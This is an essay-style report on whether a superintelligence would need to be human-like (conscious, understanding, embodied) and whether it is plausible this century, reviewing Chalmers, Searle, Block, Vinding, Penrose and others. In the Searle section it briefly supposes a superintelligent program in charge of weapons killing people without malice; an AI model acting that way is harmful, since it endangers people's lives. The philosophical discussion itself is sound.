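# Whether superintelligence will be human-like, and what that means for its plausibility this century

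## What superintelligence is and what it would mean for one to be human-like

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually imagined as a machine, that far outperforms every human at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Many of the largest AI organisations hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can, within about ten years. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats superintelligence as a possible successor to AGI.

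Much of the philosophical resistance to superintelligence comes from philosophers who think it would require something no machine can have, such as consciousness, an understanding of what it is doing, a body, or the complexity of a human brain. Others reply that a machine could outdo people at everything and be nothing like them. The two sides often use "superintelligent" and "human-like" in different senses, so both terms need to be defined first.

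The idea of superintelligence goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

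The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. Companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences by this definition. They can do things no individual can, but Bostrom says they are not intellects, and they are worse than one person at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a live conversation with the scientific community.

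Most later writers quote the definition in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which this report also uses. On this definition, an intellect is superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom remarked that the definition is noncommittal about how a superintelligence is built and about qualia, the felt qualities of experience. *AI as IA* (2025), a work on using AI to enhance human thinking, reproduces this remark. The definition alone therefore doesn't imply that a superintelligence must be conscious. Anyone who thinks it must be needs a further argument that performance at that level is impossible without consciousness.

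These definitions differ somewhat in how demanding they are. A machine that outperformed everyone at everything except one minor skill would meet Bostrom's definition but not Good's, read literally. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to be more capable than large organisations of people, whereas Bostrom compares it with individual brains.

### Chalmers's ladder

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with numbered premises, and many philosophical discussions start from it. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI", in this special sense, is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

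1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two. He qualifies all three with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a successful ban would be a defeater.

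Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise, one from the possibility of simulating a brain and one from evolution. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce something as good, and faster. The extension premise rests on the claim that the method that first produces AI will probably be one that engineers can improve to make more intelligent systems. Some methods can't be improved in this way. Human reproduction, for example, creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing doesn't lead to more intelligent children. Programs and learning algorithms look more promising, since their makers nearly always find ways to improve them.

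Amplification is Good's intelligence explosion. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers grants that the thesis could be false. Suppose a 10% gain in one generation leads to only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, the total gain would level off at about 21% above human level, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

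Objections about consciousness, understanding and brains mostly apply to the equivalence premise. Chalmers points out that even this premise is not strictly necessary, because a system well below human level could in principle start the progression to superintelligence if it could improve itself. But the whole argument depends on being able to compare the intelligence of very different systems, which some philosophers deny is possible.

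### Human-level and human-like

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a level of performance, and most definitions of AGI also describe one, so neither has to resemble a person. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which thinks as well as humans do, from human-like intelligence, which thinks through processes comparable to those of humans. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but a system could be either without the other. An accurate model of a slow, forgetful person, for example, would be human-like but well below human level at most things.

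Researchers can measure AI against people without expecting it to work the way people do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match and proposes comparing systems with people on each of them, but it leaves the mechanism open. Other researchers want the definition of AGI to require human-like mechanisms. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, describes this as one of the choices that divide the field. It suggests a reason to leave mechanisms out of the definition: whether human-like results depend on human-like processes is an empirical question, which a definition should not settle in advance. That seems right. If the definition of AGI included consciousness, "AGI must be conscious" would be true by definition, but we would learn nothing from it about what machines will be able to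 do.

"Human-like" can refer to at least four kinds of likeness discussed in the literature, and people often mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

- **Pattern of ability.** A system is human-like in this sense if it finds easy what people find easy and hard what people find hard. A superintelligence cannot have human *levels* of ability, by definition, but its profile might still be ours scaled up, or it might be wildly uneven.
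- **Inner process.** Here the likeness lies in how the system gets its answers. Two pupils can hand in the same correct sum when one worked it out and the other had memorised it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, mark the same contrast when they call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us on intellectual tasks and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms.
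- **Consciousness and understanding.** This covers whether the system has any experience at all, and whether it grasps what its own words mean. One could hold that a machine had either without the other, but philosophers who deny machines a mind tend to deny them both.
- **Motives.** People want company, status, food and (mostly) to go on living. A machine might pursue some of these, or something no person has ever cared about. Chalmers expects AI made out of human brains to share our basic values, and sees no such assurance for AI that people design in other ways.

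A being could be human-like in some of these ways and not in others. A scientist from another planet, for example, might come from a species that evolved in the dark under several miles of ice, and might solve in an afternoon problems that have occupied our physicists for decades. She is conscious and understands the physics better than we do, but her nervous system contains nothing resembling a cortex, and she reaches her results by steps no human could follow. She cannot tell two human faces apart, and neither praise nor danger moves her. She is therefore human-like only in having consciousness and understanding. If she were as good at nearly everything else as she is at physics, she would be a superintelligence.

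The definition may still require a superintelligence to be slightly human-like. Bostrom's 1998 list of fields includes social skills, and anything that surpasses people socially must be able to predict what they will feel and say. It could probably pass for a person when that was useful. But it could imitate feelings without having them, so this likeness may be limited to outward behaviour, and whether its inner processes, consciousness and motives would be human-like remains open.

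### How developers train present AI systems

Whether superintelligence will be human-like is an open question partly because of how developers train language models, the best-known AI systems. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the first stage of training, the network processes an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and predicts at each point which word or piece of a word comes next. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. After a vast number of repetitions, the network predicts text very well, having learned from the text alone without being told how a person arrives at the next word.

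Developers then train the model further, on examples of helpful answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The method is much older than language models. Bostrom recounts in *Superintelligence* that Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon reached championship level in 1992 by learning from games against itself.

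Training a system to predict human text rewards it for matching what people wrote, while training it on a score for the right answer rewards anything that works, whether or not a person would have thought of it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that systems which learn by self-play, evolutionary search or large-scale exploration can pass human performance without imitating anyone. Present models get both kinds of training, so we cannot tell how human-like they are from their training alone and must also examine what they do and what goes on inside them.

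### The common form of the objections

Most of the objections that appeal to the human mind share a structure. For some feature F:

1. A superintelligence must have F. (Call this the requirement claim.)
2. Machines cannot have F, or cannot have it this century. (The impossibility claim.)
3. So superintelligence is not plausible this century.

F might be consciousness, understanding, a body, or the complexity of a living brain. This pattern of argument is about as old as the field. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, traces the version about consciousness to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine thought, in which Turing responded to it.

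The argument is valid if F means the same thing in both premises, but much of the trouble with it comes from shifts in that meaning. Understanding, for example, could mean the ability to use what one knows correctly in new situations. A superintelligence surely needs that ability, but we can test whether machines have it. Understanding could also mean a felt grasp of meaning. No test of performance will settle whether a machine has that, so the claim that machines can't have it is harder to refute, but it is then not obvious that a superintelligence needs it. An objection that uses the first meaning in premise 1 and the second in premise 2 is invalid.

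The first of two ways to resist is to deny that F is necessary. *Computing Machinery and Knowledge* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell doing this for consciousness: "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters." Chalmers responds similarly to John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. For the purposes of the argument, he measures intelligence by behaviour, because machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any experience.

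The other way is to deny that machines must lack F. Roger Penrose argued that human thought depends on physical processes that no ordinary computation can reproduce. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be an ordinary computer. If brains use some special quantum process, engineers might build devices that use it too.

The choice of reply affects what kind of superintelligence to expect. If F is unnecessary, a superintelligence may well lack it. If F is necessary and machines can have it, any superintelligence will be human-like in at least that respect.

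Chess is the standard example of a requirement claim that failed. Bostrom recalls that in the late 1950s several experts thought whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Great chess seemed to demand abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps some insight into the opponent's thinking. But a special-purpose algorithm on fast processors was enough. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and it could do nothing except play chess. A superintelligence would need to be competent at nearly all tasks, and a feature that is unnecessary for any single task might still be necessary for that breadth. So the history of chess is a reason to distrust requirement claims, but I don't think it refutes the ones about general intelligence.

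### What "plausible this century" asks for

Superintelligence is plausible this century if its probability of arriving by 2100 is high enough that a sensible person would take it into account. There is no exact threshold, but one chance in ten is clearly high enough and one in a billion is clearly too low.

Calling superintelligence plausible this century claims more than logical possibility, which requires only that the idea contain no contradiction, but less than a prediction that it will happen. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave 2021 for the singularity, meaning the intelligence explosion. Both dates passed without either event. These misses are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they do not make superintelligence improbable over a whole century.

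In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half. Surveys of experts gave a median date of 2075 for a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. Bostrom, writing in 2014, thought this too confident, but took the surveys to suggest a "fairly sizeable chance" by mid-century. These estimates are for human-level AI. Superintelligence requires the further steps Chalmers describes, so its probability by any given date can be no higher. More recently, in 2026, Genewein and colleagues wrote that AGI may be a decade away or less, though they allowed that current methods could reach their limits by 2030.

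Raising a doubt is therefore not enough to support an objection that depends on two premises. Suppose someone thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a superintelligence must be conscious and, independently, a two-thirds chance that no machine will be conscious by 2100. The chance that both are true is four in nine, which leaves a five-in-nine chance that consciousness is no obstacle. In that case, only something else, such as a war or a shortage of computing power, could prevent superintelligence.

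## The view that superintelligence needs consciousness or understanding

The case for requiring consciousness or understanding starts from the ordinary meaning of "intelligent". We call a person intelligent because we think she understands what she is talking about, and we take it back if we learn that she copied her answers from a friend. On this view, if a machine understands nothing, all its answers are in a sense copied. Having more and better answers would not make it a superintelligence, just as it would not make a library one.

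This reasoning could lead to the conclusion that a machine without understanding would not really be intelligent, however well it performed, or that it could not perform at a superhuman level. Only a limit on performance would stop machines from outdoing us at science, business or war. The best-known arguments, from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, are about whether a machine is really intelligent, and they set no limit on how well it could perform. Magnus Vinding and David Pearce do argue for such a limit.

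### The Chinese Room

Searle's main example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a set of programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the answer isn't in the story. Schank's programs could do this too, because they stored general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories and explained how people understand them, a position Searle called "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

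As a test, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him which symbols to send back in response to which shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, his replies answers, and the rules the program. In time the programmers write such good rules, and Searle gets so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

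Yet he doesn't understand the Chinese stories. When the people outside give him stories in English, he knows they are about hamburgers, but with the Chinese stories he knows only which symbols follow which. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. In Searle's terms, the program has syntax (rules for arranging symbols) but no semantics (meaning).

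AI researchers at Berkeley replied to Searle that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Researchers at Yale proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, but Searle said the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols he couldn't understand. Others suggested a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, Searle imagined the man opening and shutting valves in a vast network of water pipes, laid out like those neurons. The right answers would come out, but he thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understood them.

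Searle's answer about memorising is weaker than he thought. A man who has memorised the program might correctly answer questions in Chinese about the plot of a story and be unable to tell the plot in English. The two sides disagree about whether the process that produces the Chinese answers amounts to a second understanding, separate from his own, and his ignorance of the plot doesn't settle that. Searle's answer is therefore open to the charge he made against the Berkeley reply, that it begs the question.

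Whoever is right about that, the room's answers are just as good. Searle has to stipulate that they match a native speaker's, because nobody would credit the room with understanding if it produced bad Chinese. We can stipulate answers as good as we like. Suppose the questions ask, in Chinese, for a cure for a disease that no doctor has been able to cure, and the rules are good enough that Searle sends out a correct recipe. The patients would recover even though he had no idea what he had written.

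Searle thought that a machine could understand. *The Chinese Room Argument*, an encyclopedia entry, describes his aim as showing that digital computers can never understand language or think, but he concluded only that nothing understands *solely* because it runs the right program. In his view, people are machines that think, and an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain would think too. He said that whether a different chemistry could supply those powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. So even if a superintelligence had to understand things, Searle's argument would not rule out building a machine that does.

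In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle wrote that a revolt of superintelligent computers is not a real danger, because such machines would literally have no intelligence, motivation or agency. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that the danger lies in what the machines do. Searle granted that behaviour is enough for flying planes and winning at chess, but argued that malice must be real to be a threat, and that real malice requires consciousness. He may be right about malice, but a program in charge of weapons could kill people without hating them, just as a chess program beats people without wanting to win.

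### Block's look-up table

In 1981 Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacked the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, and not being cleverer than somebody else. His target was a definition based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On the version Block thought best, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He then described a machine that has this capacity and, he thought, no intelligence:

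1. English has a finite number of typable words, so there are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A very large and clever team lists all those in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the replies convincing, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that conversation's second sentence.
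4. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on like this for the whole hour.

This machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other.

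Block thought that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own rather than merely echo its programmers, just as a child's intelligence is her own however hard her parents worked to produce it. It wouldn't have to process information the way we do, either. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but work quite differently inside, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that some inner processes, such as looking up stored answers, do not count as thinking, whatever behaviour they produce. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later article, disputes this, arguing that a machine that looks up stored answers lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

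The table would also be enormous. Suppose there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. The table would hold about 10^1500 conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. That is a fair reply to someone defending a definition, but we can learn very little about what real machines can do from an argument that works even if nobody could build the machine.

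The table could be superhuman, even though a table that people fill in contains only what they thought of. Block points out that the list could, as a matter of logic, come into existence without programmers. Such a table might contain proofs that no mathematician had found, and the proofs would be correct even though the table had no more intelligence than a toaster.

### Maudlin on judging by output

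In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment that some present AI systems already have general intelligence. They defined general intelligence in the usual way, by the range of cognitive tasks a system can do. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the look-up table again in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He objected that the definition fails immediately, because a large enough look-up table could do any task that involves typing and nobody would call it intelligent.

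Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour and should treat machines the same way. Maudlin thinks this misdescribes how we judge people. When we credit someone with intelligence, we infer that it best explains what she says, and a good inference uses all the available information. We know that she is human, has a normal brain and isn't secretly using a phone. We also know that engineers built the machine, and that it neither grew up nor went to school. Maudlin compares this to judging fruit. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree. If you knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, you would need more evidence, and wanting it wouldn't be prejudice.

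Another commenter asked whether any level of performance would by itself persuade Maudlin. He said no, citing the look-up table as proof. He added that language models show that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the visible universe.

Maudlin is right that knowing how a system works should affect what we infer from its behaviour, but the look-up table doesn't justify his remark about language models. It shows only that something unintelligent could produce good output. Showing that language models are unintelligent would take evidence about how they work. They can't be using such a table, because no such table would fit in the universe. AI systems have also proved theorems that no person had proved, so at least some of their answers can't be echoes in the way that Jones's chess moves are.

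The fruit comparison also has a limit when applied to superintelligence. A wax apple looks real but fails as soon as somebody bites it, whereas a machine that gave superhuman answers to every kind of problem would be more like a factory-made apple that tasted right and was nourishing. A botanist might care a great deal that this apple never grew on a tree, but a hungry person would have no reason to.

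### Whether wisdom needs experience

In *Consciousness*, an excerpt from his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding starts from Bostrom's older definition of superintelligence, which requires it to excel in fields including general wisdom and scientific creativity. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and Vinding thinks he was wrong to do so.

Vinding argues that general wisdom includes wisdom about ethics, and that some of the hardest ethical questions concern suffering, such as whether reducing it matters more than making happy people happier, and whether extreme suffering is so bad that reducing it comes before everything else. He says nobody can make an informed judgment on these questions without knowing what suffering is like, and only a conscious being can know that. He says the same about the philosophy of mind and any science that depends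 on accurate reports of experience, since an unconscious system has no experience to report. He concludes that such a system would fall short of the best humans in several fields and so could not meet the definition of superintelligence.

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), David Pearce reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of "general". He argues that general intelligence can't be narrower than human intelligence, and some people spend their lives exploring unusual states of consciousness. So what he calls a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would have to master the subjective properties of mind as well as the formal ones. He compares a system that can't grasp pleasure or pain to a supposedly intelligent person who can't do basic arithmetic.

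A system without conscious experience could probably give the best answers to most practical questions about suffering. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can tell you how bad the pain is likely to get and which drug will help, because many patients have described it. A machine could draw on far more testimony than any doctor has time to read. Vinding could fairly object that the doctor has at least had a toothache and can use that to imagine a kidney stone, whereas the machine would never have felt any pain.

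The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a neuroscientist, Mary, who lives in a black-and-white room and knows everything about the physical processes of colour vision, but not what it is like to see red. She could still predict which shades people will confuse and how they will describe red. She could also write a good description of red herself, and readers couldn't tell from it that she had never seen the colour.

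Ethics is harder to test because there is no agreed list of correct answers. The people who argue over whether suffering matters more than happiness have all suffered, and they still disagree, so experience alone doesn't supply the answer. Experience might still be necessary, because perhaps one learns how bad agony is only by feeling it. A machine that gave the right verdict would then be repeating what people who had felt agony said. Like the complaint about Jones's chess, this objection concerns where the verdict came from and gives us no reason to expect a worse one.

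In one kind of case, a lack of consciousness would also limit a system's output. An unconscious system couldn't be the first to report what a previously undescribed state of consciousness is like, and would have to rely on conscious observers who had experienced it. This gap is narrow, and Bostrom's later definition allows for a few gaps because it requires superiority only in *virtually* all domains.

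Pearce also argues that consciousness can't be a by-product of the brain with no effects, because it causes us to talk about it. If experience has a function in people, a machine without it might lack something useful. That is possible, but something else can often serve the same function. Pain makes you pull your hand off a hot stove, and a temperature sensor can make a robot do the same. Pearce grants that machines without experience have beaten people at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and can model the weather and thermonuclear reactions with superhuman speed and accuracy. A machine that surpassed everyone at physics, engineering and strategy but had to ask people what grief was like might not count as full-spectrum, but that would make little difference to most people who hope for superintelligence or fear it.

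Pearce also claims that classical digital computers can never have conscious minds of their own. A mind combines colours, edges and motions into single objects, and he conjectures that this depends on quantum states in the brain that last less than a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. He admits this is speculation but thinks future instruments could test it.

### What it costs to measure intelligence by behaviour

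Chalmers avoids much of this dispute by stipulating that behaviour is the measure of intelligence, meaning a system's physical outputs and its dispositions to produce them. This is enough to answer Searle and Block, who never denied that a machine could produce the outputs. It doesn't answer Vinding and Pearce, who expect the outputs themselves to fall short in some fields, but it makes clear that they would have to show a shortfall in behaviour.

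The stipulation gives up the ordinary meaning of "intelligence." Block's look-up table counts as intelligent under it, and "there will be superintelligence" no longer implies that there will be any new minds. It also leaves open whether the machines could suffer, and whether a future with machines and no people would contain anyone to enjoy it.

It also leaves a problem about evidence, because a system's dispositions include how it would answer questions nobody has asked yet, which we can't observe directly. A pupil who has memorised last year's exam paper may do well on it and badly on this year's, so to predict her marks you need to know how she got her answers. Maudlin's demand to know how a machine works is therefore still reasonable under Chalmers's stipulation, because that knowledge helps us predict the machine's performance.

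In a 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers offered to drop the stipulation. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield had worried that AI would leave out understanding. Chalmers answered that his argument works even if we equate intelligence with understanding. If people can emulate a brain, they can create a machine with human-level understanding, and the rest of his argument follows as before. Searle would reject the first step, since he thinks an emulated brain would understand no more than the water pipes do. This version of the argument therefore depends on whether copying a brain's organisation also copies its mind.

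### Functionalist and biological views of consciousness

Chalmers is a functionalist about consciousness, so he thinks it depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Biological theorists hold that only biological systems can be conscious, and Chalmers counts Searle and Block as sympathetic to this view. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but nobody knows how neurons could be either, and he sees no difference in principle between the two.

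In his main argument, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons with silicon parts, one at a time. He assumes that a computer can reproduce what each neuron does, so each new part responds to its neighbours exactly as the old one did. The person therefore behaves the same throughout and keeps saying that she is conscious. Chalmers sees three possibilities for what happens to her experience.

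- **It vanishes suddenly.** At some point replacing a single neuron, or a tiny part of one, would take her from full consciousness to none. Chalmers finds this extremely unlikely.
- **It fades.** Halfway through she might see only in black and white, while sincerely insisting that the sunset is as red as ever. She would be conscious and badly wrong about her own experience, with nothing amiss in how she functions.
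- **It stays.** She is as conscious at the end, when her brain is all silicon, as she was at the beginning.

Chalmers concludes that the third is by far the most plausible. If so, a system's organisation determines whether it is conscious, and a good enough simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious. Searle's side can reply that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers agrees, but says that some properties do carry over to a simulation, since a simulated computer really is a computer. He counts consciousness among those properties because of the replacement argument.

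The argument is persuasive but not conclusive, and Chalmers conceded in his 2012 reply that fading experience is strange but logically possible. The argument also covers only machines that duplicate the brain's organisation, so it leaves open whether a superintelligence designed differently would be conscious.

Biological views of consciousness have revived with the recent interest in AI consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New Paper in Draft*, names Rosa Cao, Ned Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth as recent critics of the standard arguments that consciousness could exist in materials other than ours. They stress that humanlike consciousness might require the specific biological material we are made of. This doesn't imply that an unconscious machine would be less capable than a conscious one. To be an objection to superintelligence, the argument also needs a claim, such as Vinding's,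 that superintelligence requires consciousness.

Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue, on the other side, that consciousness probably doesn't require our particular biology. They start from what they call a Copernican principle, after Copernicus's lesson that astronomers shouldn't assume we occupy a special place in the universe. Complex beings with sophisticated behaviour have probably evolved, or will evolve, many times in the observable universe, and some of them are probably made of very different stuff from us. It would be a strange coincidence if the only conscious ones were us, or us and the few others made of the same stuff.

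This argument relies on a guess about life elsewhere, though a reasonable one. It also supports a conclusion only about other evolved creatures, and Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether it extends to computer chips. A biological theorist could accept that sophisticated behaviour arises in many materials and still deny that consciousness does. She would then have no reason to rule out a superintelligent computer, but she would expect it to have no experiences.

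## The view that human intelligence cannot be reproduced in a machine

Searle and Block granted that a machine might give all the right answers but denied that it would have a mind. Other critics doubt that a machine could give all the right answers, because they think human intelligence depends on something that engineers cannot put into a machine, such as mathematical insight, bodily skill or the complexity of the brain. One group of cognitive scientists also claims to have proved that no machine could learn to behave as we do in any practical amount of time.

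But a machine that can't reproduce everything we do might still beat us at nearly everything, so each argument needs a further step before it counts against superintelligence.

### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a list of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them, exact enough that anyone could check a proof without understanding it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to write, in any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, a statement usually called G that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, then G would be false and the system would contradict itself. So a consistent system can't prove G, and since G is the claim that the system can't prove it, G is true.

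In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which has an appendix against the argument, quotes his key premise, that every machine is "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". From there the argument runs:

1. If a machine that does arithmetic is consistent, there is a statement G that it can't prove.
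2. A human mathematician can see that this G is true.
3. So she can do something the machine can't, and her mind is not that machine.
4. The same goes for every other machine, so her mind is not a machine at all.

The usual objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised at about the same time, is to the second step. The mathematician knows that G is true only if she knows that the machine is consistent. She can prove that *if* the machine is consistent, then G is true, but the machine can prove that too. To know more than the machine, she must establish that it is consistent. The machine is supposed to be a copy of her own mathematical mind, so its program would be far too long for her to read through and rule out a contradiction. She can't establish its consistency by introspection either. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that seemed plainly true to him, and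 in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they were inconsistent.

People also seem to have blind spots like the machine's. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which derives limits on language models from Gödel's result, accepts that human reasoning has the same limits if it also works as a formal system.

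In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to repair the argument. Suppose a system F contains every method of proof available to a certain mathematician. She believes her methods are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. So she reasons that if she is F, then F is sound, and so is the larger system that adds "I am F" to it. That larger system has its own G, and she has just worked out that this G is true if she is F. But the larger system was supposed to contain everything she could work out on that assumption, and it can't prove its own G. So she isn't F. In this version she doesn't have to read the program, but she still has to know that her methods are sound, and Frege was wrong when he thought he knew that about his. Chalmers thinks all arguments of this type fail, though they still have defenders. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), a case against AGI, relies on both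 Lucas and Penrose.

Even if Lucas were right, a superintelligence would lose very little. Each machine would be unable to prove its own G, but a second machine with one more axiom could prove it, and nobody needs such a statement to design a bridge or a drug. His argument counts against superintelligence only if a machine must recognise every truth that a human mathematician can, and Bostrom's definition doesn't require that. Penrose would answer that G is only one sign that mathematical understanding as a whole is beyond computation. If so, computers should be visibly poor at finding new proofs, but they have already proved theorems that no person had.

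Chalmers's reply to Penrose, that engineers might copy any special quantum process in the brain, relies on Penrose's own view that the brain is a physical mechanism. Selmer Bringsjord, in a commentary on Chalmers's article, tried to rule out this reply. He argued that people can do things no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do, that AI is limited to what a Turing machine can do, and that nothing at that level can ever create something above it. Chalmers answered that if people are natural systems with such powers, then some natural process supplies them, and even an ordinary AI could use that process if it could observe and manipulate physical things. He added that if people are themselves at the Turing level, then that level includes mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think Einstein was near the top of it.

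Nobody has shown that human thought depends on a quantum process that computers can't reproduce. If it does, superintelligence is less likely this century, because neuroscientists would have to find the process and engineers would have to copy it before 2100. The resulting machine would be human-like in its inner process, and it would probably come late.

### Skill, bodies and culture

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI of his day, which applied explicit rules to symbols. He argued that human skill mostly doesn't work like that. For example, you can recognise your sister across a crowded station without measuring the distance between her eyes, and you could explain very little of how you did it. Bojan Žalec (2024), in *Human-like Artificial Intelligence and Superintelligence*, picks out two of Dreyfus's claims. The first is that people take in a whole before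 dividing it into parts, which they do only if they need to. The second is that a baby recognises faces by means of its human body, so a robot would need a body sufficiently like ours to have an intelligence like ours.

Dreyfus was largely right about rules. Programmers never managed to write good enough rules for seeing or conversation, and the systems that now do these things are neural networks, which learn from examples. But his argument didn't rule out machines that work in some other way. As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus allowed that the brain may be a mechanism that operates below the level of symbols, and engineers can build such mechanisms too.

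Žalec adds that an AI has to see an enormous number of faces to learn to recognize them, whereas a baby may need only a few looks. That is true of a network trained from scratch, but a phone learns its owner's face in seconds because the manufacturer has already trained its network on other faces. Evolution presumably gave the baby a similar head start. A system that needs more examples to learn a task can also end up better at it than one that needs fewer.

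As Žalec reports it, the claim about bodies concerns only what a robot would need for *human-like* intelligence. Three contributors to a 2012 symposium on Chalmers's article worried more broadly about what AI would leave out. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed the body, the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture, and Greenfield understanding. Chalmers replied that if the body and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they could simulate a brain along with its physical and cultural surroundings. Heylighen also suggested that an AI without values would stop improving at some point, since values need a rich environment, and Chalmers replied that the AI could be given one.

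This reply is convincing about what is possible, but Chalmers was defending a forecast of AI within centuries. He thought people would probably be able to simulate the brain's cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for the remaining details of neurons and the brain's overall structure, and one more for the body and its environment. He meant these figures to be conservative, but they put the simulated person with a body and a culture at around 2300.

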